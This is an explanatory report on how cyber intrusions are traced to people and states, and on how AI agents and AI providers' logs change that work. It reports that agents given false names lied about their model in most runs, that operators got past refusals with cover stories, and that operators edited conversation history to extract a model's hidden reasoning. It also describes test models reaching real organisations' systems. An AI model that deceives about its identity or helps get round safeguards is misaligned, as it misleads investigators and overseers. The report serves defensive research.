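# Attributing AI-enabled cyber operations: what AI providers' records change

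## How cyber intrusions are traced to people and governments

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into somebody else's computers, usually to steal information, extort money or do damage. Attribution means working out who was responsible. A company that has lost its product designs wants to know whether a criminal gang or the government of a rival company's country has them. A prosecutor needs to know whom to indict, and a government needs to know which country or group to protest to, sanction or retaliate against. They all start with much the same evidence, the traces an intruder left on the victim's network. The intruder may be on another continent and may have tried to look like somebody else.

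Investigators have traced cyber intrusions to people and governments since at least the 1990s, and the kinds of evidence they use have changed slowly. Intruders can now hand part of the job to an AI agent, a model that runs in a loop with software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Many of the most capable models run only on the computers of the companies that sell access to them, called providers. A provider may therefore hold a record of what the intruder asked for, which targets the agent worked on and what it took. This record is a new kind of evidence, and its value depends on what investigators could already establish without it, and how firmly.

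### From a machine to a government

Investigators can attribute an intrusion at four levels. The lowest is a machine or an account, such as the server that sent the commands or the email address that delivered an infected attachment. Above it are the person at the keyboard, the organisation that person works for, and the state, if any, behind the organisation. Evidence that settles one level may not help with the next. A server log can show which address a command came from but not who was typing, and a photograph can identify a person without showing who paid them. US intelligence analysts therefore treat attribution as a series of judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists them in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017): whether the incident was isolated, who probably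 carried it out, what the motive may have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a case that clearly shows how investigators can trace an intrusion to a person and then to a government. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, had identified an intruder who used the handle "cpyy" in a set of coordinated break-ins. Registration data tied the handle to the name Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", and Hartley used the buildings, equipment and military hats in the pictures to work out a location in the Zhabei district of Shanghai, which was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army. Only the handle came from the intrusions; the evidence linking it to Chen and the unit came from other sources. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing,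 though they add that FireEye and Kaspersky, two other large security firms, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

In this case, the last step, from army unit to state, needed almost no further evidence because an army is part of the state, but this step is often harder. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, then assume that Iran gave the orders, although the evidence does not fully support the link. Identifying the activists would not establish whether Iran was responsible, and international law has its own tests for deciding that.

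### What each kind of evidence can carry

Most investigations start from indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders can search for in their own systems. An indicator may be an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), a domain name, or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file and the same for every identical copy). Indicators are good for finding more victims, but their value for attribution varies widely. The security company Trend Micro grades them before an investigation begins, from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for how firmly the information ties to the intruder. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* explains that a lone IP address starts at D4, because people constantly rent, share and reassign addresses, while custom-built malware starts at A2. The grades are Trend Micro's own convention, and Hilt gives no error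 rates for them.

Custom malware is useful evidence for attribution because somebody had to write it, and its code can link it to their other work. When the spying program Duqu was discovered, researchers were reasonably certain that its authors had also written Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The two shared important modules, and Duqu's authors had evidently worked from Stuxnet's source code, which was not widely available, rather than just the compiled copies that any victim could capture. This is strong evidence of a common origin, but it doesn't identify who wrote the programs. A lot of other malware is for sale or free to download, and some suppliers equip several groups at once, so shared code may show only that two groups have the same supplier. An intruder can also use another group's tools to pass for that group.

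Servers and domain names also connect operations, because setting them up takes money and effort and intruders therefore reuse them. US prosecutors relied partly on domain name servers when they indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014. An intruder may own a server, rent one, or hijack one without its owner noticing. If the server is rented, the hosting company has registration details and logs. If it is hijacked, the address in the victim's logs belongs to an innocent party.

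Analysts also look for working habits, which they call tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A group might always write to junior staff in a certain style and then move through the network by remote login, installing the same program as it goes. Habits last longer than addresses, but a careful impostor can learn them from published reports, and AI agents may weaken this kind of evidence further.

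The choice of target can hint at whether an intruder is a thief after credit card numbers or an intelligence service after political and military plans. The code used in the Ouroboros operation contained search terms such as "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". These terms rule out most ordinary criminals, but several governments may want the same documents. Intruders can also choose victims to mislead investigators, so Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tells its analysts to ask whether the list of victims looks designed to implicate someone else.

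Working hours and language can be striking evidence of where intruders come from, but they are weak proof. According to the 2014 indictment, the five officers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. CrowdStrike placed another campaign in Russia because its developers had mostly compiled their software during the Russian working day. Kaspersky's researchers found Spanish computer settings and Spanish slang in a spying program they named Careto, after a word its developers had used for one of its modules. Rid and Buchanan call both kinds of trace easy to fake, and even a genuine time zone covers several countries. Investigators still use them to corroborate what they suspect on other grounds. Planted traces of this sort are called false flags, and an invented persona can also serve as one. "Guccifer 2.0", who passed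 stolen Democratic Party material to journalists in 2016, claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. ODNI judged with high confidence that Russian military intelligence was using the persona.

Operators' mistakes identify them more directly than anything on the victim's network. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a request for technical help, which included an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on the anonymising service Tor before joining a chat system that the FBI was watching. Someone could stage a mistake like these, but Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators' errors or their failure to think about forensics, so the public record of successful attribution is skewed towards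 careless operators.

Intercepted communications and human sources are the evidence most likely to reveal an order or a motive. The standard example is Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA, universities and other American targets that came to light in 1998. The FBI's investigators struggled at first. From early 1999, a military task force added intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Former members of the investigation told Rid and Buchanan that this evidence, which went well beyond the traces on the networks, allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. These sources need checking too, because informants can lie and an adversary can send false messages over a line it knows is tapped. Outsiders can seldom check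 them, because agencies rarely publish such material for fear of losing the source.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process with three layers, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the tactical layer, analysts study how the intrusion happened, including how the intruder got in, what code and servers were used, and which files the intruder looked for. On the operational layer, they combine those findings with non-technical information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have mounted it, while considering several hypotheses. The best example Rid and Buchanan give is Stuxnet, whose makers needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and, for testing, centrifuges of the same model. Hardly anyone outside a few governments could have had both. The strategic layer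 concerns who was responsible, why they did it, and what response makes sense. Here senior officials ought to press the analysts for other explanations and, if the stakes are high enough, may ask a separate team to redo the whole analysis.

Investigators sometimes start at a higher layer, as when an intercepted message prompts the search for technical traces. But certainty tends to fall at the higher layers. Forensic specialists can often establish from the machines alone how an intruder got in, whereas a motive is a hypothesis to test, and technical detail may do nothing to settle it. Rid and Buchanan therefore attach great importance to aperture, intelligence officers' term for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. They conclude that only states have a wide enough range to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

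Rid and Buchanan's summary is that attribution "is what states make of it". Governments decide how much effort an incident deserves, mostly according to the damage, and when the answer is good enough to act on. The time and skill available, and how careful the intruder was, limit what investigators can find. Skilled people are still scarce, and Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) remark in *Rising From the Ashes* that attribution techniques go largely unused as a result. Rid and Buchanan's account has held up well as a description of how good investigators work, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. Almost all its examples come from reports that security companies chose to publish, and intruders rarely confirm such findings by confessing.

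### Clusters before names

Analysts usually start by grouping activity that seems to belong together and giving the group a label, rather than by asking which government was responsible. Lee's *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* distinguishes using made-up names such as "Sandworm" from "true attribution" to a person, an organisation or a state. Readers of a company report can mistake such a name for an identification when it may only be a label for grouped activity.

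Unit 42 has published its rules for moving from an activity cluster to a named threat group. A cluster normally needs at least two related events. Suppose a bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file, a second bank reports an infection by a file with the same hash, and a blog post connects that hash to a suspected campaign. Analysts may then open a cluster, record why they think the link is more than coincidence, and give it a label such as CL-STA-0001, where STA marks a suspected state motive. They don't need to know who is behind the activity. Once they are confident that a single actor is responsible, usually after at least six months of observation, they promote the cluster to a temporary threat group. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources on the adversary and its capabilities, infrastructure and victims. Unusually rich data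 can shorten the process.

Unit 42 placed one of these temporary groups, TGR-STA-1030, in Asia, according to the technology news site The Biggish. It based this on the group's tools, activity that fitted the GMT+8 time zone, regional priorities in its targeting and the handle "JackMa" in its infrastructure. An impostor could have faked any of these. Faking all four would be harder, but together they are still better evidence for a region than for a country. Firms also draw the boundaries of a cluster differently, so one may track as a single campaign what another splits in two. This is partly why the same intruders go by several names.

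### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence analysts who name someone to express two kinds of uncertainty, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood concerns the event itself, and analysts express it in words with set numerical ranges: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

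ICD 203 does not define low, moderate or high confidence. The three levels come from the National Intelligence Council, according to a National Intelligence University paper (2024), and the agencies have disagreed about the criteria. In the usual wording, which Mediaite's *No, U.S. Intelligence Has Not Concluded Russian Bounty Story Was a ‘Hoax’* reproduces, high confidence implies few gaps in the intelligence, few assumptions and a low potential for deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher level. Low confidence suggests evidence that is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", as Fortune (2025) put it when the CIA favoured a laboratory origin for COVID-19 at that level. Private firms have borrowed these terms, and Sophos defines them in nearly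 the same words.

The two scales, probability and confidence, are hard to keep apart in practice. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but the National Intelligence University paper treats "almost certainly" with low confidence as nonsense, since evidence too poor for confidence is too poor for near certainty. The paper also notes that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". Even so, the labels can be informative. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances of election, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgment and the NSA had moderate confidence. That difference concerned motive, where Rid and Buchanan would expect attribution to be least certain. The agencies had no such difference over Russian military intelligence's part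 in releasing the stolen emails.

### How a hosted agent works

The methods described so far rely on evidence held by the victim, the intruder, the companies whose servers the intruder used, or an intelligence service. When the intruder uses an agent that runs on an AI provider's model, some of the evidence is in the provider's records.

The operator, the person or group directing the agent, runs a program on their own computer that sends text over the internet to the provider. The text contains the operator's instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The program also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The model runs on the provider's machines and produces a reply, which is often a request for an action, such as scanning a range of addresses or trying a password on a login page. The operator's program carries out that action, either from the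 operator's own machine or from a server the operator has rented or hijacked. It then adds the result to the text and sends it back, and the model produces the next request. This can go on for hundreds of rounds with little or no human typing.

The victim's logs record connections from the machine that carried out the actions and may contain no trace of the AI provider. The provider receives the instructions and the reported results, but it does not observe the break-in and cannot tell from a request alone whether the operator's program carried it out. Some providers, however, run certain tools, such as web search, on their own machines. An operator who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, needs no provider.

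Third parties, such as the companies that rent out servers, have held evidence of intrusions before. But a hosting company's records mainly show who paid and which machines connected, whereas an AI model provider receives the operator's instructions, often in ordinary language, and much of the data returned from the victim's network. The provider therefore holds part of the evidence, but how far that evidence can help link an account to a person, an organisation or a state is an open question.

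## How AI agents change the traces left at the victim

An intruder who works through an AI agent still leaves logs, files and addresses on the victim's network. Analysts read these traces partly as a record of choices, such as which weakness the intruder tried first, which tools came next and how carefully the intruder cleaned up. When an agent does the work, the model makes many of those choices, so two groups that use the same model and free tools may leave similar traces. A skilled intrusion is also weaker evidence of a government with trained experts, because the skill may have come from the model. An intruder who wants to pass for a known group can also tell the agent to copy that group's methods.

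Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) that AI agents "fundamentally undermine" attribution based on an intruder's working habits (TTPs). They base this claim on an experiment in which one model imitated five well-known hacking groups.

### One model, five identities

APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a well-resourced group, usually working for a state, that gets into networks and stays there. The five groups in the experiment were APT28 and APT44 (better known as Sandworm), both from Russian military intelligence; APT29, from Russia's foreign intelligence service; APT41, a Chinese group that combines state espionage with theft for profit; and Lazarus, from North Korea. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, has a page for each of the five that lists the techniques the group has used.

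Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, was the attacker in every run. For each run it received a profile of one group, which the researchers had written from that group's MITRE page. The profile first assigned the model the group's identity, such as APT28, then described the group's aims, habits and preferred techniques. The rest of the operator's message, which covered where to start and what to achieve, was the same for every group on a given network.

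The researchers used two practice networks. One simulated a technology company, with about 20 machines, few internal barriers and some unchanged default passwords. The other came from a military exercise and had about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, with firewalls separating the parts. A second AI agent defended each network and got a half-hour head start to change passwords and close security gaps. The defender was also Claude in half the runs, and in the other half it was a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work. Each of the five groups was run on both networks against both defenders, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

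The attackers compromised the enterprise network in all ten runs, taking full control of two to twelve machines each time. In all ten military runs, the defenders held out or the two sides reached a stalemate. The scoring was not entirely consistent. The paper's definition of a compromise required control of three machines or of the system that manages all the accounts, yet one enterprise run counted as a compromise when the attacker controlled only two firewalls. A military run in which the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, counted as defended. Even so, the layout of the network clearly mattered far more than which group the agent imitated.

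Balassone and colleagues measured the imitation by counting techniques. If an agent uses ten techniques and seven of them appear on the group's public list, its precision is 70 per cent. If the list has 50 entries, those seven are only 14 per cent of it, so an agent can have high precision while doing little of what the group is known for. On the enterprise network, precision ranged from 55 to 80 per cent.

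| Profile | Country | Techniques observed | Of these, on the group's list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Coverage of the lists was much lower. Across the 20 runs, the agents used between 4 and 34 per cent of the listed techniques they could have used on those networks.

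Whatever the profile, the agents in all 20 runs began by scanning the network, looking for services to connect to and guessing passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only once an agent was well inside the network. In the military runs, the defenders stopped the attackers near the edge, so almost nothing was left to distinguish the groups. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the agents also logged in to the defenders' own remote-management tool, using a password the defenders had not changed, and sent commands through it to the rest of the network. None of the five profiles mentions this step.

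### How far the experiment supports a collapse

Balassone and colleagues warn that anybody with access to a suitable model can now impersonate a state's hackers well enough to fool investigators. They also warn that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and are too generic to tell apart. Generic traces would leave an analyst without an answer, but they would not lead the analyst to blame Russia or North Korea. The researchers reconcile the two warnings by assigning them to different stages of an intrusion, with generic behaviour early and imitation later. That is reasonable, but their evidence for successful impersonation is weak.

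Precision does not measure how distinctive an imitation is. The paper's lists place at least a dozen techniques under all five groups, including breaking in through an internet-facing application and moving between machines by remote login. An agent that uses one of these scores a match whichever group it is imitating. To show that an agent resembled APT28 in particular, the researchers would have to score its run against the other four lists and score some runs in which the agent had no profile. They report neither comparison. Their lists also include techniques that MITRE connects to a group only through software the group has used, which makes a match easier.

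The agents had orders to imitate, so the precision figures apply to deliberate imitation. They don't show that a criminal who uses Claude for ordinary theft would look like APT28 by accident. The finding that agents converge is more relevant to that case, but the design made convergence likely. Every attacker used the same model, agent software and tools, and started from the same place. The management tool that so many of them took over was available with its original password in every enterprise run unless the defender changed it. Human intruders might well have taken it over too, but the experiment included none for comparison. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attacking model and, in the main experiment, one piece of agent software. A preliminary test with different software that two of the co-authors wrote reproduced distinctive behaviour for APT28 and APT29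 only.

The paper also did not test whether experienced analysts could name the intruder from the logs. Its statement that defenders could not distinguish the groups is an inference from lists of techniques. The attacking model compiled those lists from the logs, and a human supervisor then checked them.

Analysts investigating a real intrusion would also have more evidence. None of the agents used custom malware, encrypted their communications with compromised machines or removed forensic traces, although several of the real groups are known for doing so. The experiment had no rented servers or domain names to investigate, and the researchers chose the victims, so there was no motive to consider. A six-hour run is also far shorter than the six months Unit 42 usually watches a cluster before promoting it.

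Two of the companies involved could benefit commercially if customers believe that AI has overturned older methods, though the paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics develops the agent software and supplies the defensive model used in the experiment, and CYBER RANGES provides practice networks to governments and armed forces. The paper does reproduce the core of each group profile and most of the operators' instructions, so other researchers can repeat much of the test.

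Lists of techniques were never strong evidence by themselves, and the experiment gives investigators good reason to rely on them even less. The experiment did not test whether an impostor could also imitate the malware, servers, choice of victims and timing.

### What a false flag took in 2018

The best-known earlier attempt to frame another group is Olympic Destroyer, malware that wiped computers around the 2018 Winter Olympics. Within days, research teams had found features in it that pointed to groups in China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE.

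The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools write a small hidden record into each program they build, listing the tool versions used. Kaspersky's researchers wrote on Securelist, the company's research site, that the record in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program. The two programs also deleted files in a similar way. Kaspersky's accounts differ on whether the match fooled anyone at the company. *The Olympic false flag* describes a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, but the researchers wrote on Securelist that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning.

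The motive did not fit Lazarus, nor did some of the evidence Kaspersky gathered at an affected site in South Korea, so the company's researchers checked the hidden record against the program itself. The record listed a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another copy of the malware with a genuine record. That copy was apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and they think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the record.

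Balassone and colleagues gave their agents a profile of Sandworm that attributes Olympic Destroyer to the group and includes the clues planted in that attack in its description of the group. An agent that imitated Sandworm faithfully might therefore have to leave traces that point to someone else.

The forger in 2018 had to understand an undocumented part of a file format and gamble that a researcher would look there. A model could probably supply much of that knowledge now, and an agent could apply the same forgery to every copy, which would have prevented the later slip. It would still be hard to keep all the traces consistent, including those the forger does not know exist. Kaspersky's researchers looked more closely because the supposed culprit had no good reason to attack, and they exposed the forgery by comparing two kinds of evidence from the same file. Such cross-checks matter more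 when imitation is easier, and an analyst who has only a list of techniques cannot make them.

### Skill as a sign of state backing

For decades, investigators tended to attribute sophisticated operations to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals, as Otto recalls in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Sophisticated operations needed specialists, and governments could afford to hire them. Anthropic has published a statistical study of banned accounts and a set of individual cases that both provide evidence that this inference no longer works well.

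For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's use of Claude and matched the summaries to the MITRE catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. They suggest that five years earlier such a range might have signalled a mature, well-resourced operation. Skill made only a small difference. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study.

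Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. With skill removed from the score, the correlation between skill and the rest was 0.28, which means skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The account holder behind GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a state-sponsored espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100 but used just 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage after another with little human help.

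This is useful evidence that breadth and skill no longer go together, but it bears on attribution only indirectly. The score measures how worrying a case of misuse is, and Guru and colleagues do not compare state-backed users with other users. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they give no comparable figures from before people had such models. Their data also come from Anthropic's records, and a victim would see only some of these techniques because many of the requests concerned preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 had Claude help write malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network.

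The large share of malware writing matters because a group that can easily have a model write a new program for each operation has less reason to reuse old code. Without that reuse, analysts lose the kind of link that connected Duqu to Stuxnet.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) went further and said that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its cases included a Russian espionage group, criminals who stole data for extortion, and a lone French-speaking activist who used stolen API keys to attack European political parties and media. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Another case involved a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. One of the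 group's automated programmes identified more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Much of the software needed to run agents this way is now free to download, so the method no longer indicates a particular kind of group.

These cases show that individuals and small teams can now do work that would once have suggested that a state was involved. They don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases. The undergraduates are also an imperfect example, because they may have had a government connection. Anthropic describes their group's work as espionage and says the group collected material matching state intelligence priorities.

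Some kinds of sophistication should remain more useful for attribution than others. Good code and quick work are now easy to produce, but a commercial AI model could not have supplied the inside knowledge and the test centrifuges behind Stuxnet. Investigators can still ask what an operation required besides expertise.

### GREYVIBE's mistakes

In May 2026, the Finnish security company WithSecure described a group it calls GREYVIBE, which had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025 (WithSecure, 2026). The group used AI at almost every stage. In *GREYVIBE*, Hassan Nejad found signs of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram in the group's fake websites, its malware and the commands it ran on victims' machines. He suggests that AI may have helped the group avoid reusing older code that could connect it to earlier operations. He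 found no definitive link to any group WithSecure already tracked.

The group was nevertheless careless. One of its programs, which Hassan Nejad thinks an AI model helped to write, had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it. WithSecure used these flaws to watch some of the group's activity over an extended period. The group's control panels and many of the comments in its code were in Russian. Its developers' and operators' computers had Russian settings and were set to Moscow time, as were the servers. The operators' activity over several months matched the Moscow working day. Group members had also uploaded test versions of their malware to public scanning sites.

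To fake all these clues, an impostor would have had to keep up the pretence for months, partly in places outsiders were never supposed to see. A false flag is therefore much less likely than if the only clue were a few Russian words in a file. The evidence that the operators spoke Russian and worked on Moscow time is good, and it hardly depends on the techniques they used.

The evidence of a government's role is weaker. Hassan Nejad has high confidence that the group's activities match Russian state interests, based mainly on its targets and what it took from them. But a group can serve a government's interests without taking its orders. He also has moderate confidence that GREYVIBE has ties to cybercriminals, and low-to-moderate confidence that current or former criminals belong to it. For instance, some infected machines had received software for mining cryptocurrency, which is unusual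 in espionage. It remains unclear whether the members work inside a state-backed group, take assignments from the state or belong to a mixed team. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* also reports that the researchers are confident about the operators' language and location but less so about their status.

Relying on malware alone misled WithSecure. The company first thought that GREYVIBE had developed one of its main programs and was the only one using it, but later found the same program in apparently unrelated criminal operations.

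GREYVIBE shows that intrusions can still be attributed when the intruders use AI. The flawed program suggests that AI can even add to the evidence when operators deploy code they have not properly checked. But this is one case, and WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate. A disciplined group with the same models would probably leave fewer clues.

### Recognising the model

Even if sharing a model and software makes agents' traces look alike, those traces may reveal which model and software the agents share. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to identify both with honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract intruders. Their decoys offered an agent something valuable, such as login details, but first required it to state which model it was and, in some versions, to write a short document such as a maintenance note. Agents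 often complied because these requests looked like part of their task.

Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90 per cent of runs on two of these decoys, mostly because the agents gave their own names. Writing style alone identified the model in roughly half the runs, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. They used a separate decoy to identify the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, from details such as how long it waited for a slow reply. This picked the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

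An operator can easily tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the agents complied in 92 per cent of runs, and the accuracy of a method that relied on the stated name fell from 95 per cent to 8 per cent. Writing style still identified the right model in 77 per cent of these runs, but the classifier had samples from all six models and chose from only 15 candidates. Real investigations involve many more candidates, and operators can switch between them.

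These results show that agents built on different models leave different traces. This limits the convergence that Balassone and colleagues found, because their 20 runs all used the same attacking model and software. But a criminal and an intelligence officer who choose the same model and harness would produce the same result in one of these decoys, so the method cannot identify who is responsible. It can still help investigators decide where to look next, because if the model runs only on its provider's computers, that provider may have a record of the intrusion.

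## What an AI provider records about an intrusion

A provider's record of an intrusion consists of model calls, each with an input from the operator's program and an output from the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider logs the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every call. Providers usually also have payment details and the network addresses their customers connect from.

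Suppose an operator uses an AI agent to steal a shipping company's customer contracts. The agent scans the company's network, finds an old file server, logs in with a guessed password and copies a folder. The provider can confirm part of its record of this theft, but the rest comes from the operator's program.

### Inputs, outputs and tools

The first input contains the operator's instruction, perhaps to get into the company's network and copy the contracts. It can be strong evidence of purpose, because the operator has to describe the job before the agent can do it, but it may also contain lies meant to get the model's help. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators of GTG-1002 told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. In another case, a user claimed to represent a US defence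 manufacturer while writing a proposal for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy.

The output is the only content that the provider's own machines produced, so the provider can vouch for it directly. It shows what the operator received, such as a working program or a refusal, but not what the operator did with it.

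Some outputs are tool requests, which name a tool and the details it needs, such as the file server's address and a password to try. A request identifies the target and the intended step precisely, but the operator's program could have blocked or changed the step.

The tool result arrives in the model's next input. It may be a list of open services, a login confirmation or the text of the contracts. It is the best evidence in the record of what the intruder obtained, but the operator's program supplies it, so it could come from a practice network or contain invented data.

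Each call usually repeats much of the conversation so far, because the model otherwise has no memory of it, so a single late call may preserve most of a session. The operator's program assembles this history and can alter it, including the model's earlier replies. Investigators who still have the earlier calls can check for changes by comparing them with the later copy. Anthropic describes editing the history as a common way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. With its Fable 5.1 model, it began to stop new API accounts from changing the messages that precede that reasoning.

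### Times, accounts and addresses

The provider timestamps each call with its own clock, which an intruder cannot reset. In GTG-1002, Claude received thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That estimate excludes anything the operators did outside Claude. Call times are a poorer guide to an operator's time zone when agents run on a schedule overnight. Analysts then need to separate instructions a person typed from those a program sent, and the record may not distinguish them.

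A session identifier can link a scan, a login and a theft as parts of one operation. Operators can avoid this by splitting the work across sessions. Anthropic found that a weapons-development group in northern Yemen did so to keep any single session from revealing its purpose. Saved notes can still link these sessions, because some groups' agents store target lists and stolen passwords and load them again the next day.

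Account details sometimes link an account directly to an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with two known threat clusters. The email address used to register at least one of them had also sent phishing messages, according to other reports. But accounts don't always correspond to individual people. OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts to one Russian-language operator, while Anthropic found a single account through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If the intruder uses a stolen API key, the account belongs to another victim.

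Payment records can lead to a bank that has checked its customer's identity, unless the card is stolen or the user has hidden behind an intermediary. Anthropic says people working for the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's models. They paid with virtual cards, registered with disposable email addresses and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

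The network address may show where the operator's program ran, and it can connect accounts that otherwise look separate. But it may belong to a VPN, which routes its customers' traffic through its own machines. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN address in two surveillance cases that it linked to Chinese security bodies. A shared VPN address is a reason to compare the accounts, but many unrelated customers may use the same VPN.

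### What email companies and cloud hosts lack

Email companies have long held the contents of messages, and a cloud host may have an intruder's files on its disks. But a human intruder does not have to write down the aim of an operation, and can encrypt stolen files before storing them on a rented server. An AI agent has to be given the aim in words, and the model can only analyse files that reach it in readable form.

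The instructions can reveal motives that no victim could work out from its own logs. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys from an AI company and then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. Each victim would have seen an attempt to steal its credentials, but the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it tried and failed to reach in more than a dozen ways.

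A provider's records can also show whom the operator chose to attack, including targets the agent failed to enter. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The records may also show how the work was divided between people and the AI. In that campaign, people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the use of stolen passwords, while Claude did most of the scanning and testing. Operators also use chatbots for office work. The people behind an online influence operation had ChatGPT write and polish work reports that revealed how they thought about operational security, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

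Some operators reveal who they are in conversation. Three Iranian propaganda groups used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, then repeatedly told it their locations, institutions and roles. Anthropic checked these statements against the branded footers on the groups' documents and against public sources. Such statements are more credible than a cover story told to get past a refusal, because they defeated the users' precautions. They will become less credible as operators learn that providers read these conversations and publish what they find. Anyone can type a false employer into a prompt, whereas the forger behind Olympic Destroyer had to copy an obscure record from one program into another.

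Tool results can give investigators a list of what was stolen. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. The supplier's customers might have found nothing unusual on their own networks, so they might first have learned of the theft from an AI provider's warning.

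An AI provider can know of an intrusion before the victim does. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of tests of its models' hacking skills, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models were meant to work in simulated environments, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. In three cases they had accessed or interacted with the systems of real organisations, and two of these organisations did not know until Anthropic told them.

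Anthropic did this review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, so the evidence had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's files until then. The transcripts could also have misled a reader, because the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access and that everything was simulated, and only their later actions could show otherwise.

### What happens out of sight

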